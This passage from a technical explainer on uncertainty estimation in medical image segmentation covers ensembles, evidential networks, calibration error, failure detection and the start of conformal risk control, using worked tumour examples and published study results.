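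If only one of the five networks detects the metastasis, as in the last row, the mean is still well below 0.5, so the mask leaves the metastasis out. But mutual information rises to 0.51 bits, more than in the first row, and a map of it would highlight the spot.

The variance of the outputs is a simpler measure of disagreement, and Ziaee and Ovens use it to describe all methods that produce several predictions. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* prefers mutual information because variance is highest when the mean output is 0.5, whether or not the runs agree. This is true of p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of the voxel's label, which is 0.25 in both of the first two rows. However, the variance between the five outputs is 0.128 in the first row and 0 in the second.

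### What the split into two uncertainties assumes

Researchers usually treat expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the image or labels) and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty (gaps in what the model has learned). This interpretation assumes that the networks in the ensemble are a fair sample of all the networks consistent with the training data. In theory, the average includes every possible set of network weights, with those that fit the data better counting more, but in practice it may include only five.

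The interpretation also assumes that each network's own probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the edge of a tumour is so blurred that half of all experts would include a certain voxel. Five calibrated networks would each give it a probability of about 0.5, as in the second row of the table. If the networks were overconfident, some might give it 0.9 and others 0.1, much as in the first row, and the formula would then treat the ambiguity of the image as a lack of knowledge.

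Tests of how well aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated have their own weaknesses. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that many studies have found the two to be entangled. It describes the ValUES benchmark as the most comprehensive of these studies for segmentation, but criticises it for testing methods for each type of uncertainty separately rather than in combination. ValUES also simulated ambiguity by randomly swapping labels in street scenes, which is a poor imitation of expert disagreement about a boundary.

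Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty test-time augmentation measures. Wang and colleagues class it as aleatoric. According to Valiuddin and colleagues, ValUES divides it into aleatoric and epistemic parts, in the same way as an ensemble's uncertainty. A fully trained network should give the same answer for a scan and its mirror image, so more training could remove any disagreement between the two, which makes that disagreement epistemic.

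### Why a map of voxels cannot describe a choice between shapes

Suppose our patient's tongue tumour may extend into a lobe of 1 ml, or 1,000 voxels measuring 1 mm on each side. The lobe is either all tumour or all inflammation, with equal probability. A calibrated network gives every voxel in it a tumour probability of 0.5. An uncertainty map correctly shows uncertainty throughout the lobe, but it does not show that the voxels must be either all tumour or all inflammation.

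An ordinary segmentation network in effect treats voxels as independent, so the probability of a whole mask Y for an image X is the product of the probabilities of its voxels:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_i p(Y_i \mid X)$$

Drawing a mask from this distribution is like tossing 1,000 separate coins. It produces a speckled lobe that no expert would draw, with a volume between 0.47 and 0.53 ml about 95% of the time, although the true volume is either 0 or 1 ml. The total entropy is 1,000 bits, which is far too high for a single yes-or-no question. Valiuddin and colleagues give a similar example in which a circle could be in either of two positions on a small grid. The true entropy is 1 bit, but the pixel entropies add up to about 112 bits.

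The map would look the same if the tumour extended into exactly one of two such lobes. Every voxel in both lobes would have a probability of 0.5, so any threshold would include both lobes or neither, and either mask would be wrong.

A network that samples whole masks can represent such choices. In the Probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl and colleagues introduced in 2018, an ordinary U-Net extracts features from the image. A second network takes the same image and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z. The software draws one value of z at random, copies it to every position in the image, and combines it with the U-Net's features in the last few layers to produce a mask. Because the same z affects every voxel, the lobe can appear or disappear as a whole. Sampling another complete mask takes little extra computation, because only the last layers have to run again with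 a new z.

During training, a third network sees both the image and an expert's outline, and learns which values of z would reproduce that outline. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid Y,X)}\left[\log p(Y \mid z,X)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z \mid Y,X)\,\|\,p(z \mid X)\right]$$

The first term rewards masks that match the expert's outline. The second term penalises differences between q, the distribution of z that the third network derives from the image and the outline, and p, the distribution that the second network predicts from the image alone. In the clinic there is no expert outline, so z is drawn from p, and without this penalty the values drawn might not correspond to realistic masks.

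PHiSeg, which Baumgartner and colleagues published in 2019, uses random values at several scales instead of one. Coarse-scale values can change the overall shape of the mask, and fine-scale values can change the details of its edge. Stochastic segmentation networks, which Monteiro and colleagues proposed in 2020, add correlated random variation to the raw scores, so that neighbouring voxels tend to change together.

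Researchers often test these models on LIDC-IDRI, a collection of CT scans with lung nodules outlined by several experts. The generalised energy distance measures how closely a set of sampled masks matches the set of expert outlines, with lower values meaning a closer match. Valiuddin and colleagues list a distance of 0.310 for the Probabilistic U-Net, 0.262 for PHiSeg and 0.212 for a newer diffusion model, which is slower because it builds each mask by removing noise in many steps. These figures are only loosely comparable because the first two come from later studies rather than the models' developers, and because evaluation methods vary. A search for common ground between published benchmarks found more than ten.

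Models in the Probabilistic U-Net family sometimes produce nearly identical masks, even though they can produce more varied ones. For these models, mutual information measures disagreement between masks drawn with different values of the random variable z. This disagreement counts as aleatoric uncertainty, rather than epistemic as it would in an ensemble, because z is supposed to represent ambiguity in the image.

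Ensembles and dropout also produce a complete mask on each run. The individual shapes are lost only when the software averages the masks into a map. Keeping all the masks from a five-member ensemble would preserve the shapes, but would show at most five alternatives.

### From voxels to a lesion, a volume or a patient

To decide which patients' outlines to check first, a clinic needs one number per patient. The simplest is the sum or average of the entropy over all voxels. But large tumours have more boundary and so more uncertain voxels, which tends to raise their sums even when their outlines are good. Background voxels can also outweigh a small tumour in the sum. Sahlsten and colleagues analysed a cube of tissue with sides of 144 mm, or about three million voxels. If each background voxel had an entropy of 0.001 bits, together they would contribute about 3,000 bits, while a 0.5 ml node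 in which every voxel had the maximum entropy of 1 bit would contribute 500.

Researchers can remove the effect of the background by averaging the entropy only over voxels inside the mask. Sahlsten and colleagues tested several such measures. But with these measures, a lesion outside the mask contributes nothing to the score, however uncertain its voxels are.

Another measure compares the volumes of the individual masks. Its formula is the standard deviation of the volume divided by the mean:

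$$CV = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}$$

If all five members of an ensemble mark the 30 ml tongue tumour and two of them also mark the 0.5 ml node, the mean volume is 30.2 ml, the standard deviation is 0.24 ml, and the coefficient of variation is 0.8%. Sahlsten and colleagues classed a scan as uncertain when this coefficient was about 20% or more. By that standard our patient's outline looks very reliable, and it also has a high Dice score, because the node is small compared with the tumour.

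To compute lesion-level uncertainty, software can combine the five masks, group the marked voxels into lesions, and count how many masks include each lesion. The tongue tumour appears in all five masks and the node in two, which is a clear reason to look at the node. The count cannot reveal a lesion that all five masks miss.

### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

Evidential networks are designed to estimate uncertainty from a single run. Sensoy and colleagues introduced them for classification in 2018. In *Region-based evidential deep learning to quantify uncertainty and improve robustness* (2022), Li, Nan and colleagues adapted the approach to brain tumours, arguing that earlier methods were inconsistent and required a lot of computation.

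Instead of one probability per voxel, the network outputs two non-negative numbers, e₁ for evidence of tumour and e₀ for evidence of healthy tissue. They define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of the tumour probability p is:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_0, \alpha_1), \qquad \alpha_0 = e_0 + 1, \quad \alpha_1 = e_1 + 1$$

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\text{mean} \times (1-\text{mean})}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1+1}$$

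With no evidence either way, every value of p is equally plausible, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.083. With 50 units of evidence on each side, the mean is still 0.5, but the variance is only 0.002. A softmax output of 0.5 cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

The network has to learn what counts as evidence, and it can get this wrong. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that a single evidential network can give unreliable uncertainty estimates. One reason is that it has only one set of weights, so it cannot show what a differently trained network would have predicted.

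### An evidential ensemble for meningioma

In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (2026), Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues addressed this weakness by combining five evidential networks. Their system outlines meningiomas, the most common type of primary brain tumour, on MRI and gives a range for each tumour's volume. Doctors often monitor these tumours for years, and a range can help them judge whether an apparent change in size is real or measurement error.

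The researchers trained the networks on 1,655 scans from 788 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). An earlier network had drawn the labels, and people then removed labelled regions that were clearly wrong. If they only removed labels and never added any, tumour that the earlier network had missed could have stayed unlabelled, and all five new networks would have learned from the same omission.

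In the preprint *Segmenting with Confidence*, Guennoun and colleagues tried to make the networks differ in other ways. They trained each network on a different resampling of the patients, from a different random start and with a different strength of penalty for overconfident mistakes. One ensemble used five networks of the same design, and a mixed ensemble combined three designs. Based on the preprint's training times, the mixed ensemble would take about 900 hours, more than five weeks, to train on one pair of graphics processors. Using it is much quicker, because each of the five networks runs once per scan, compared with 20 runs for the Monte Carlo dropout models in the same study.

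The system divides the variance at each voxel into two parts. Guennoun and colleagues call the average variance of the five Beta distributions "aleatoric-like" and the variance between their five means "epistemic-like". The hedged names are appropriate. A network with no evidence has a large Beta variance, which the formula counts as aleatoric-like although it represents ignorance. If all five networks had strong evidence for a probability of 0.5, both parts would be close to zero, even though the voxel was equally likely to be tumour or healthy tissue. Guennoun and colleagues consider the split mainly illustrative and expect a single interval to be more practical in the clinic.

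To calculate the volume interval, the software draws 1,000 values of the tumour probability at each voxel, each time picking one of the five networks at random and sampling from its Beta distribution. It then finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the values and makes three masks:

- The high-confidence mask contains voxels where even the lower end of the range is above 0.5.
- The baseline mask contains voxels where the average of the five networks' probabilities is above 0.5.
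- The inclusive mask contains voxels where the upper end of the range is at least 0.5.

The volumes of the first and last masks are the ends of the interval. One network out of five can bring a voxel into the inclusive mask, because it supplies about 20% of the values and only the top 2.5% need to reach 0.5. But if all five networks have 49 units of evidence for healthy tissue and none for tumour, the mean tumour probability is 0.02 and the upper end of the range is 0.07, so even the inclusive mask excludes the voxel. A metastasis that all five networks missed in this way would not widen the interval.

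This method treats uncertain voxels as if they all changed together. The inclusive mask can contain all of them while the high-confidence mask contains none, so the uncertain 1 ml lobe would widen the interval by 1 ml. This is more appropriate for the lobe than the narrow range produced by treating voxels as independent. But the interval could be wider than necessary where uncertainties in different parts of the tumour are unrelated. The calculation also doesn't ensure that a 95% interval will contain the true volume 95% of the time.

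Guennoun and colleagues therefore checked the intervals on 68 other scans from 43 UCSF patients, after excluding tumours smaller than 0.3 cm³, about 8 mm across. Neuroradiologists had corrected the reference outlines for these scans voxel by voxel. The researchers then repeated the test on 353 patients from Duke University. The table gives the median Dice score and the share of scans in which the 95% interval contained the reference volume.

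| Method | Dice, UCSF | Dice, Duke | Coverage, UCSF | Coverage, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential ensemble, one design | 0.95 | 0.92 | 87% | 60.6% |
| Evidential ensemble, mixed designs | 0.93 | 0.93 | 93% | 72.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (two dropout rates) | not given | 0.92 | 66% and 72% | 17.6% to 20.7% |

At UCSF the mixed ensemble came close to the intended 95% coverage. It covered about four more scans than the single-design ensemble, a difference that could be due to chance. Both had wider intervals than Monte Carlo dropout, which explains some of their better coverage. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached a median Dice score of 0.93, but the comparison of intervals did not include it, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the evidential outputs and how much from using five networks.

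The median Dice scores also do not reflect a few UCSF scans in which the mixed ensemble's mask did not overlap the tumour at all. A neuroradiologist rated one of these tumours the hardest in the test set, and the others were small, at about 4 cm³. According to UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*, the university has applied for a patent on the method, naming three of the researchers as inventors.

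At Duke the Dice scores were almost the same as at UCSF, but the mixed ensemble's 95% intervals missed the reference volume in 96 of the 353 patients, when about 18 misses would be expected. Part of this drop in coverage may be because software had removed the skull from the Duke images but not from the UCSF test images. A hospital that checked only the Dice score after installing such a system would not have noticed that its intervals had become much too narrow.

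## Whether uncertainty maps point to the errors that matter

An uncertainty map helps a clinician only if it shows high uncertainty where the outline is wrong and low uncertainty where it is right. The volume intervals that Guennoun and colleagues tested cannot show whether a map does this, because an interval can contain the true volume even when the outline is in the wrong place.

Researchers test uncertainty in three ways, and a good result in one test says little about the others:

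- Calibration tests compare probabilities with observed frequencies.
- Error-location tests compare voxels within a scan, to see whether the wrongly labelled ones have higher uncertainty.
- Failure-detection tests compare patients, to see whether those with bad outlines have higher uncertainty scores.

Tumour makes up 3.05% of the region scanned in our patient. Software that gave every voxel there a tumour probability of 0.0305 would be perfectly calibrated but would not locate any tumour. A badly calibrated network can still locate errors. Suppose it gave its chosen label a probability of 0.999 wherever it was right and 0.98 wherever it was wrong. It would be far too confident in the wrong labels, but its uncertainty would be higher at every error than at any correctly labelled voxel.

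A related task, out-of-distribution detection, classifies a whole scan as similar or dissimilar to the training data. Mody (2026), in *Automated Quality Assurance of Deep Learning Contours in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy*, distinguishes this task from voxel-level uncertainty and warns that networks can "fail silently" on unfamiliar scans, such as those from another clinic or machine.

### How easy background flatters the calibration error

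The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the voxels into bins by probability, compare the mean probability in each bin with the share of voxels that really are tumour, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more voxels:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{observed share}_b - \text{mean probability}_b\,\right|$$

Here n_b is the number of voxels in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a network divides the million voxels of our patient's region into three bins and misses the 0.5 ml node:

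| Voxels | Number | Tumour probability | Really tumour | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently healthy tissue, including the node | 962,000 | 0.001 | 500 (0.05%) | 0.0005 | 0.00046 |
| Edge of the tongue tumour | 20,000 | 0.90 | 12,000 (60%) | 0.30 | 0.00600 |
| Core of the tongue tumour | 18,000 | 0.99 | 18,000 (100%) | 0.01 | 0.00018 |

The network is badly overconfident at the edge of the tumour, but the ECE is only 0.7% because the edge makes up just 2% of the voxels. If we calculate it only for the 100,000 voxels nearest the tongue tumour, it rises to 6.2%. An ECE therefore means little unless we know which part of the scan it covers.

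The missed node slightly improves the ECE, which is 0.66% with the node and would be 0.71% without it. A probability of 0.001 across 962,000 voxels corresponds to about 962 tumour voxels. The node contributes 500, and without it there would be none, which is further from 962.

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) criticises the ECE for being insensitive to rare but clinically relevant errors, especially in 3D scans, which can contain more than 100 million voxels, most of them background. It recommends the average calibration error, which weights every bin equally. In our example this error is 10%, which reveals the overconfident edge but not the node, because the gap in the first bin is still tiny.

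Real networks show the same contrast. *Average Calibration Error* (2024) reports results for three regions of brain tumours. A network trained to maximise the Dice score had a low average ECE of 0.09%, but its maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, was 58 percentage points. The worst bin may contain few voxels, so neither figure is a fair summary alone.

In *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment*, Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad (2026) calculated the ECE only within 10 mm of the reference contours, which excluded most of the easy background. Because that margin surrounds the reference rather than the software's mask, it would also include a structure that the software had missed. Within 10 mm of our patient's node, 3.6% of the voxels are tumour, far more than the 0.1% probability the network gives them.

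The researchers compared the standard version of nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures a U-Net for each new dataset, with a version that had a deeper encoder. They trained both to outline healthy structures on MRI scans from 55 patients with brain cancer and tested them on scans from 15 others. The deeper encoder lowered the median ECE from 0.09 to 0.06 for the optic chiasm, from 0.07 to 0.05 for the optic tracts and from 0.10 to 0.08 for the pituitary gland. It made no significant difference for the hippocampi, where the ECE was 0.14 with either version.

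Better calibration did not improve the outlines. Median Dice scores fell slightly for the chiasm (from 0.63 to 0.61) and the pituitary (from 0.64 to 0.62). Kallehauge and colleagues suggest that the standard network achieved higher overlap by drawing diffuse boundaries in ambiguous regions, but this explanation is still a guess because the test set had 15 patients from one hospital.

### Why training on Dice makes networks overconfident

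Part of the overconfidence comes from the loss, the penalty that training minimises. With cross-entropy, each tumour voxel adds −log p to the loss and each healthy voxel adds −log(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability of tumour. If 60% of the voxels with a certain appearance are tumour, the average loss for those voxels is lowest when the network predicts p = 0.6.

Dice loss works differently. It uses a version of the Dice score in which probabilities take the place of a yes-or-no mask. Take one voxel that has a true chance q of being tumour, and let p be the probability the network gives it. If we treat the tumour's total volume as fixed, the expected score is

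$$S(p) = \frac{2\,(A + q\,p)}{B + p}$$

where A is the overlap from all the other voxels, and B is their summed probabilities plus the reference volume. The score rises steadily with p if q is greater than A/B, which is about half the Dice score, and falls steadily if q is smaller. The best value of p is therefore 0 or 1, never q. With a Dice score of 0.9, training pushes a voxel with a 60% chance of being tumour towards 1 and one with a 40% chance towards 0.

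Yeung, Rundo and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating the Dice loss to handle neural network overconfidence*, changed the Dice loss itself to reduce overconfidence. Another remedy is to add cross-entropy to the Dice loss. In the brain tumour results from *Average Calibration Error*, this lowered the maximum calibration error from 58 to 43 points, and temperature scaling then lowered it to 26. For the network trained on Dice loss alone, temperature scaling lowered the error only from 58 to 55 points. Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the Dice loss lowered the error to 27.

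Recalibration does not necessarily make a map better at locating errors. In a thesis based on 45 CT scans, Reitani (2026) used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE by up to 56% without changing any mask. But for a single network with two labels, temperature scaling leaves the voxels in the same order of uncertainty, so a clinician who checked the most uncertain voxels first would find the errors no sooner than before.

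### How well maps locate errors within a scan

van Aalst, Maruccio and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of uncertainty quantification methods for deep learning auto-segmentation*, tested both calibration and error location. They trained a 3D nnU-Net to outline 19 healthy organs in the head and neck, and tested Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and test-time augmentation on ten patients. From each method they computed three maps, showing predictive entropy, mutual information and variance.

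The uncertainty-error overlap measures how well an uncertainty map locates errors, using the Dice score between the voxels the map marks as uncertain and the voxels the software labelled wrongly.

| Map | Calibration error | Uncertainty-error overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.06 | 0.45 to 0.46 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Variance | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.32 to 0.40 |

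The three prediction methods performed about equally well, so the ranges are narrow, but the choice of uncertainty map made a significant difference. This may be because mutual information leaves out the uncertainty common to all the networks. In healthy organs, much of that uncertainty lies along blurred edges, where most of the errors also occur.

Even the best map left many errors unmarked. If the uncertain region and the wrong region were the same size, an overlap of 0.45 would mean that 55% of the errors lay outside the uncertain region and 55% of the uncertain voxels were correct. The test also involved organs that nearly every patient has, so it provides little evidence about lesions, which may or may not be present.

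van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, studied prostate treatments at Uppsala University Hospital, where staff adapt the plan to a new MRI scan at each session. The patient lies on the treatment table while someone corrects the outlines, so a map that showed where to look could save time. The researchers trained a network to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum, and ran it 50 times with dropout on 65 scans from ten other patients.

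For each structure, at least 70% of the wrongly labelled voxels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of the correct ones had an entropy of 0.05 or less. The separation is clear, but correct voxels far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose that 10,000 voxels in a million are wrong and that we flag every voxel with an entropy above 0.10. We would flag at least 7,000 errors and miss up to 3,000. We could also flag up to 29,700 correct voxels, so as few as one flagged voxel in five might be wrong.

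van Lente and colleagues also divided the voxels into a "certain" and an "uncertain" group, using entropy thresholds from 0.30 to 0.36, and found a much higher Dice score in the certain group. The gap widened as the threshold rose. Some of that widening follows from the arithmetic. They calculated the entropy of each structure separately, as −p ln p, which reaches its maximum of 0.368 when p is 0.37 rather than 0.5. A threshold of 0.36 therefore selects only voxels with a probability between about 0.30 and 0.45.

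Nearly all such voxels fall outside the mask, because another label usually has a higher probability. The Dice score doesn't count healthy voxels correctly left out, so the uncertain group's score must fall towards zero even if the network labelled most of its voxels correctly. The entropies of correctly and incorrectly labelled voxels are better evidence than the gap in Dice scores that the map locates errors.

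### Why uncertainty gathers along contours

The highest entropies in the Uppsala scans lay along the borders of the structures. This is expected because the tumour probability is close to 1 in the middle of a mask and close to 0 far outside it. Unless it jumps from one voxel to the next, it has to pass through 0.5 in between. Entropy is highest at 0.5, which is also where a mask with a threshold of 0.5 has its edge. The map therefore tends to trace the outline the software has drawn, whether or not that outline is right.

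The uncertainty map stays dark over a node if the network gives all of it a very low tumour probability, because there is no predicted edge there. If the network leaves out one lobe of a tumour, the bright line on the map may follow the false boundary between that lobe and the rest of the tumour.

*Perturb-and-MPM* (2017), which used an older type of model to segment glioblastoma, found that uncertain regions corresponded well overall to wrongly segmented ones. However, the uncertain voxels lay mostly around the rim of each wrongly segmented region, with little or no uncertainty at its centre. A clinician who followed the map might therefore find the error but correct only its rim.

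Whether a pixel near a boundary counts as an error often depends on who marked the image. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) examined this with DRIVE, a set of retinal photographs in which two people had marked the blood vessels. The two disagreed about 5.3% of the pixels, and 91.7% of that disagreement lay within two pixels of a vessel's edge.

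The mutual information from dropout was fairly good at identifying the pixels on which the two observers disagreed. Its AUROC was 0.813, meaning that a disputed pixel had higher uncertainty than an undisputed one in about 81% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But among the disputed pixels, no map did much better than chance at separating the network's errors from its correct labels. An "error" here meant only that the network's label matched the other observer's, so there may have been no real mistakes for a map to detect.

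Ambiguity explained only part of why uncertainty was worse at finding errors near edges and in thin vessels than elsewhere. Most of this weakness remained when the analysis excluded disputed pixels. Some boundary errors are real mistakes that an uncertainty map does not distinguish from the ordinary blur around them.

### From a map to a list of patients to check

To decide whose outlines to check first, a department has to turn each uncertainty map into one number. Adding up the entropy favours large tumours, as described earlier. If the tongue tumour and the node were both spheres with equally blurred edges, the tumour would have 15 times the surface and so about 15 times the total entropy. Ranking by total entropy would therefore put the tumour first, even though drawing both outlines 1 mm too tight would omit 15% of the tumour and 49% of the node.

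The brain structures that Kallehauge and colleagues studied suggest a similar effect. The table gives the results for the standard network.

| Structure | Median Dice score | Median mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 0.94 | 0.00046 |
| Hippocampi | 0.82 | 0.00016 |
| Optic nerves | 0.71 | 0.000016 |
| Pituitary gland | 0.64 | 0.00000087 |
| Optic chiasm | 0.63 | 0.00000088 |
| Optic tracts | 0.56 | 0.00000065 |

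Someone who reviewed these structures from most to least uncertain would start with the brainstem, which had the best overlap, and end with the optic tracts, which had the worst. This is probably because of size, since the brainstem is by far the largest. Dice scores exaggerate the contrast because a small error lowers the score more in a small structure. But the pituitary, which had the worst surface agreement at a 1 mm tolerance, also had some of the lowest mutual information.

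Kallehauge and colleagues compared two network designs for outlining the same structure. With the deeper encoder, mutual information in the chiasm fell about 2,000-fold, which they interpret as greater reliability. The lower calibration error supports this interpretation, but the fall in mutual information alone means only that the five networks agreed more closely with one another. The masks they agreed on overlapped the reference slightly less than those from the shallower encoder. The researchers did not test whether uncertain voxels were more often wrong, and they leave to future work whether the maps would direct clinicians to the regions that need correcting.

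Dividing the total entropy by the number of voxels also makes the result depend on how much low-uncertainty background the image contains, as *Better than Average* (2026) points out. If 20,000 voxels in a scan of a million have an entropy of 0.5 bits and the rest have none, the average is 0.01 bits. Cropping the scan to 100,000 voxels around the tumour raises the average to 0.1 bits, although the outline is unchanged. Averaging only a fixed percentage of the most uncertain voxels helps if there are enough uncertain voxels to fill it. In the full scan, the top 5% is 50,000 voxels, and 30,000 of them have no entropy.

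Zenk and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested how much the choice of score matters. The pairwise Dice score was their best method for reducing predictions to one number. It averages the overlap between every pair of masks from an ensemble, so a low score means that the masks differ. Background does not affect it, and large tumours do not automatically score worse than small ones.

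To compare methods, the benchmark ranks patients by each method's confidence in their outlines, sets aside those with the lowest confidence, and measures the average error (one minus the Dice score) for the rest. It then averages this error over all possible cut-offs. For kidney tumours and for lung damage from Covid, the error was more than 0.1 lower for an ensemble with pairwise Dice than for a single network with average entropy, so the outlines that a clinic kept would have Dice scores about 0.1 higher on average. Better ranking accounts for only part of that gain, because the error also falls when an ensemble draws better masks.

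Pairwise Dice does not help our patient. Suppose all five networks in an ensemble outline the tongue tumour identically and two also mark the node. Four of the ten pairs then agree perfectly and the other six have a Dice score of 0.992, so the average is 0.995. The patient would be near the bottom of the list for checking, even though two networks marked a node that the final mask leaves out.

Defining failure by Dice score also hides these errors. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) counted a brain tumour outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.60, then repeated the analysis at 0.70 and 0.80. Uncertainty remained strongly informative at each cut-off, so the result did not depend on choosing 0.60. But a mask with a Dice score of 0.992 passes at all three, so a method could detect every failure in such a test without flagging any patient like ours.

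In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), the software outlined 17,740 anatomical structures on one large set of CT scans, and 16.5% of the outlines had a Dice score below 0.7. Disagreement between networks trained on different subsets of the patients detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for entropy. Both measures used only voxels inside the predicted structure, so the 45 structures that the software failed to mark at all had no uncertainty score, and the analysis of which outlines to review never flagged them.

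Forty-five is a small number. For healthy anatomy, a program can catch omissions simply by checking its output against a list of expected organs and reporting, for example, that the left kidney is missing, but nobody has such a list for a patient's tumours.

### Scans unlike the training data

Uncertainty may be more useful for recognising scans that the network should not be outlining. Van Lente and colleagues tested this by running their prostate network on scans of ten healthy volunteers, made with an MRI technique absent from the training data. The average Dice score for the prostate fell from 0.86 to 0.65. Mean mutual information over the whole scan was higher in every volunteer than in any patient, so a single threshold separated the two groups.

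The test was easy. The volunteers' scans differed from the patients' in contrast, and the volunteers had no prostate cancer and had not followed the drinking schedule that fills patients' bladders before treatment. Any of these differences could have raised the uncertainty, and a program could recognise the unfamiliar technique more simply by reading the scanner settings stored with the image. Van Lente and colleagues recommend further tests with image artefacts, other patient groups and other anatomy.

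Metal is a more realistic problem, since dental fillings cause streaks across many head and neck CT scans. In a congress report published by the European radiotherapy society ESTRO (2025), van Aalst describes two networks, each trained on 730 patients. In one training set 44% of the patients had metal artefacts, and in the other none did. The test compared the number of voxels with an entropy above 0.3 in ten patients with artefacts and ten without.

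| Training data | Surface Dice, no metal | Surface Dice, metal | AUROC for recognising metal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% with artefacts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| None with artefacts | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Leaving metal scans out of the training data made the outlines worse but made uncertainty better at identifying metal scans, as we would expect if uncertainty reflects unfamiliarity. But uncertainty was also higher on metal scans for the network that had trained on hundreds of them. Streaks from the metal hide the anatomy, so some of this uncertainty probably comes from the image and would remain after any amount of training. With ten patients in each group, there are only 100 pairs to compare, and the difference between the two AUROCs is equivalent to seven pairs.

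A network may outline an unfamiliar scan well or a familiar one badly, and Zenk and colleagues conclude that recognising unusual scans and recognising bad outlines may need different methods. In Uppsala, mutual information separated all ten volunteers from the patients, even though some of the volunteers' bladder outlines were probably good, since their Dice scores averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

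A map can also become less reliable on unfamiliar scans, where clinicians need it most. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) compared a new method with a deep ensemble and PHiSeg for outlining the heart's left ventricle in children's ultrasound scans, with infants as the unfamiliar group. The methods had similar Dice scores, but their maps differed. In an illustrative scan of one infant, the correlation between the entropy map and the map of errors was 0.62 for the new method, 0.44 for the ensemble and 0.07 for PHiSeg, whose uncertainty formed a thin line around the border. The ensemble missed many of the regions in infants where errors were likely. The new method also led in the study's overall results.

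Other detectors use the network's internal features instead of its output probabilities. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) takes features from several regions around the tumour that the network has marked and uses a separate classifier to detect unusual scans. Concentrating on the tumour helps with subtle differences, such as another disease in the same lung, that an average over the whole scan could dilute. But the detector examines the area around a lesion only if the network has found that lesion.

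### Whether a nodule is there at all

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a lesion exists, not just where its edge lies. An entropy map could in principle distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. If half of all radiologists would mark a small nodule, a calibrated network should give every voxel in it a probability of 0.5, so the whole nodule would be bright on the map. If everyone agreed that the nodule was there but not where its edge was, only a ring would be bright.

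A total uncertainty score could still wrongly rank an undisputed nodule above a doubtful one. With 1 mm voxels and one bit of uncertainty per uncertain voxel, a doubtful nodule 10 mm across would contribute about 520 bits. An undisputed nodule 20 mm across would contribute about 1,260 bits if it had a 1 mm layer of uncertain voxels around its surface.

Lung nodules are the usual test case because the chest CT scans in LIDC-IDRI have outlines from four radiologists. According to *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020), about 40% of the outlines in the commonly used two-dimensional version of the dataset are empty. A radiologist who saw the nodule can still have an empty outline near its top or bottom, where one radiologist's outline may end a slice earlier than another's.

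*Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) grouped the pixels in its lung data by how the four experts had voted. Uncertainty correlated with segmentation error for every model tested, but it differed only slightly between pixels where the experts had split two against two and pixels where they had split three against one. All the models were also highly uncertain about nodule pixels they had labelled correctly, which leaves little room for uncertainty to rise when the experts disagree. Giving nodule pixels more weight in training reduced the models' uncertainty about them but increased the overall error.

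Grouping by pixel does not separate doubt about whether a nodule is present from doubt about where its edge lies. If two experts marked a pixel and two did not, the other two may have seen no nodule, or they may have drawn a smaller outline of the same one.

Developers can also train a network on the disagreement between experts. Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues (2026) do this in *LEXU* to estimate uncertainty from a single run of the network. This approach needs scans that several experts have labelled independently, which most hospitals do not have.

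A method that predicts where radiologists will disagree can still fail to show where software has missed tumour. Two of four radiologists may mark a scar that is not cancer, and the method would flag it even though software that left it out had missed no tumour. If all four mark an obvious metastasis to which the network gives a probability of 0.02, a method that correctly predicts their agreement would give no warning. To find out whether training on disagreement helps reveal missed lesions, researchers would have to test it on lesions the software left out.

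LIDC-IDRI could provide only part of that test. Its usual two-dimensional version includes a slice only if at least one of the four radiologists outlined a nodule there, so a nodule that all four overlooked never enters the data.

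## Setting a limit on missed tumour with conformal methods

Conformal methods set a limit on how much tumour a mask may leave out, whereas an uncertainty map can only show a clinician where to look. Researchers run a trained network on labelled cases it has never seen and use its errors to decide how large its masks should be for future patients. The limit holds on average or with a stated probability, depending on the method, and meeting it can require masks that include a lot of healthy tissue.

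### Choosing the threshold

The simplest method for segmentation is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing about it changes from here on.
2. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in its training. These are the calibration cases.
3. Lower the threshold step by step, so that the masks grow.
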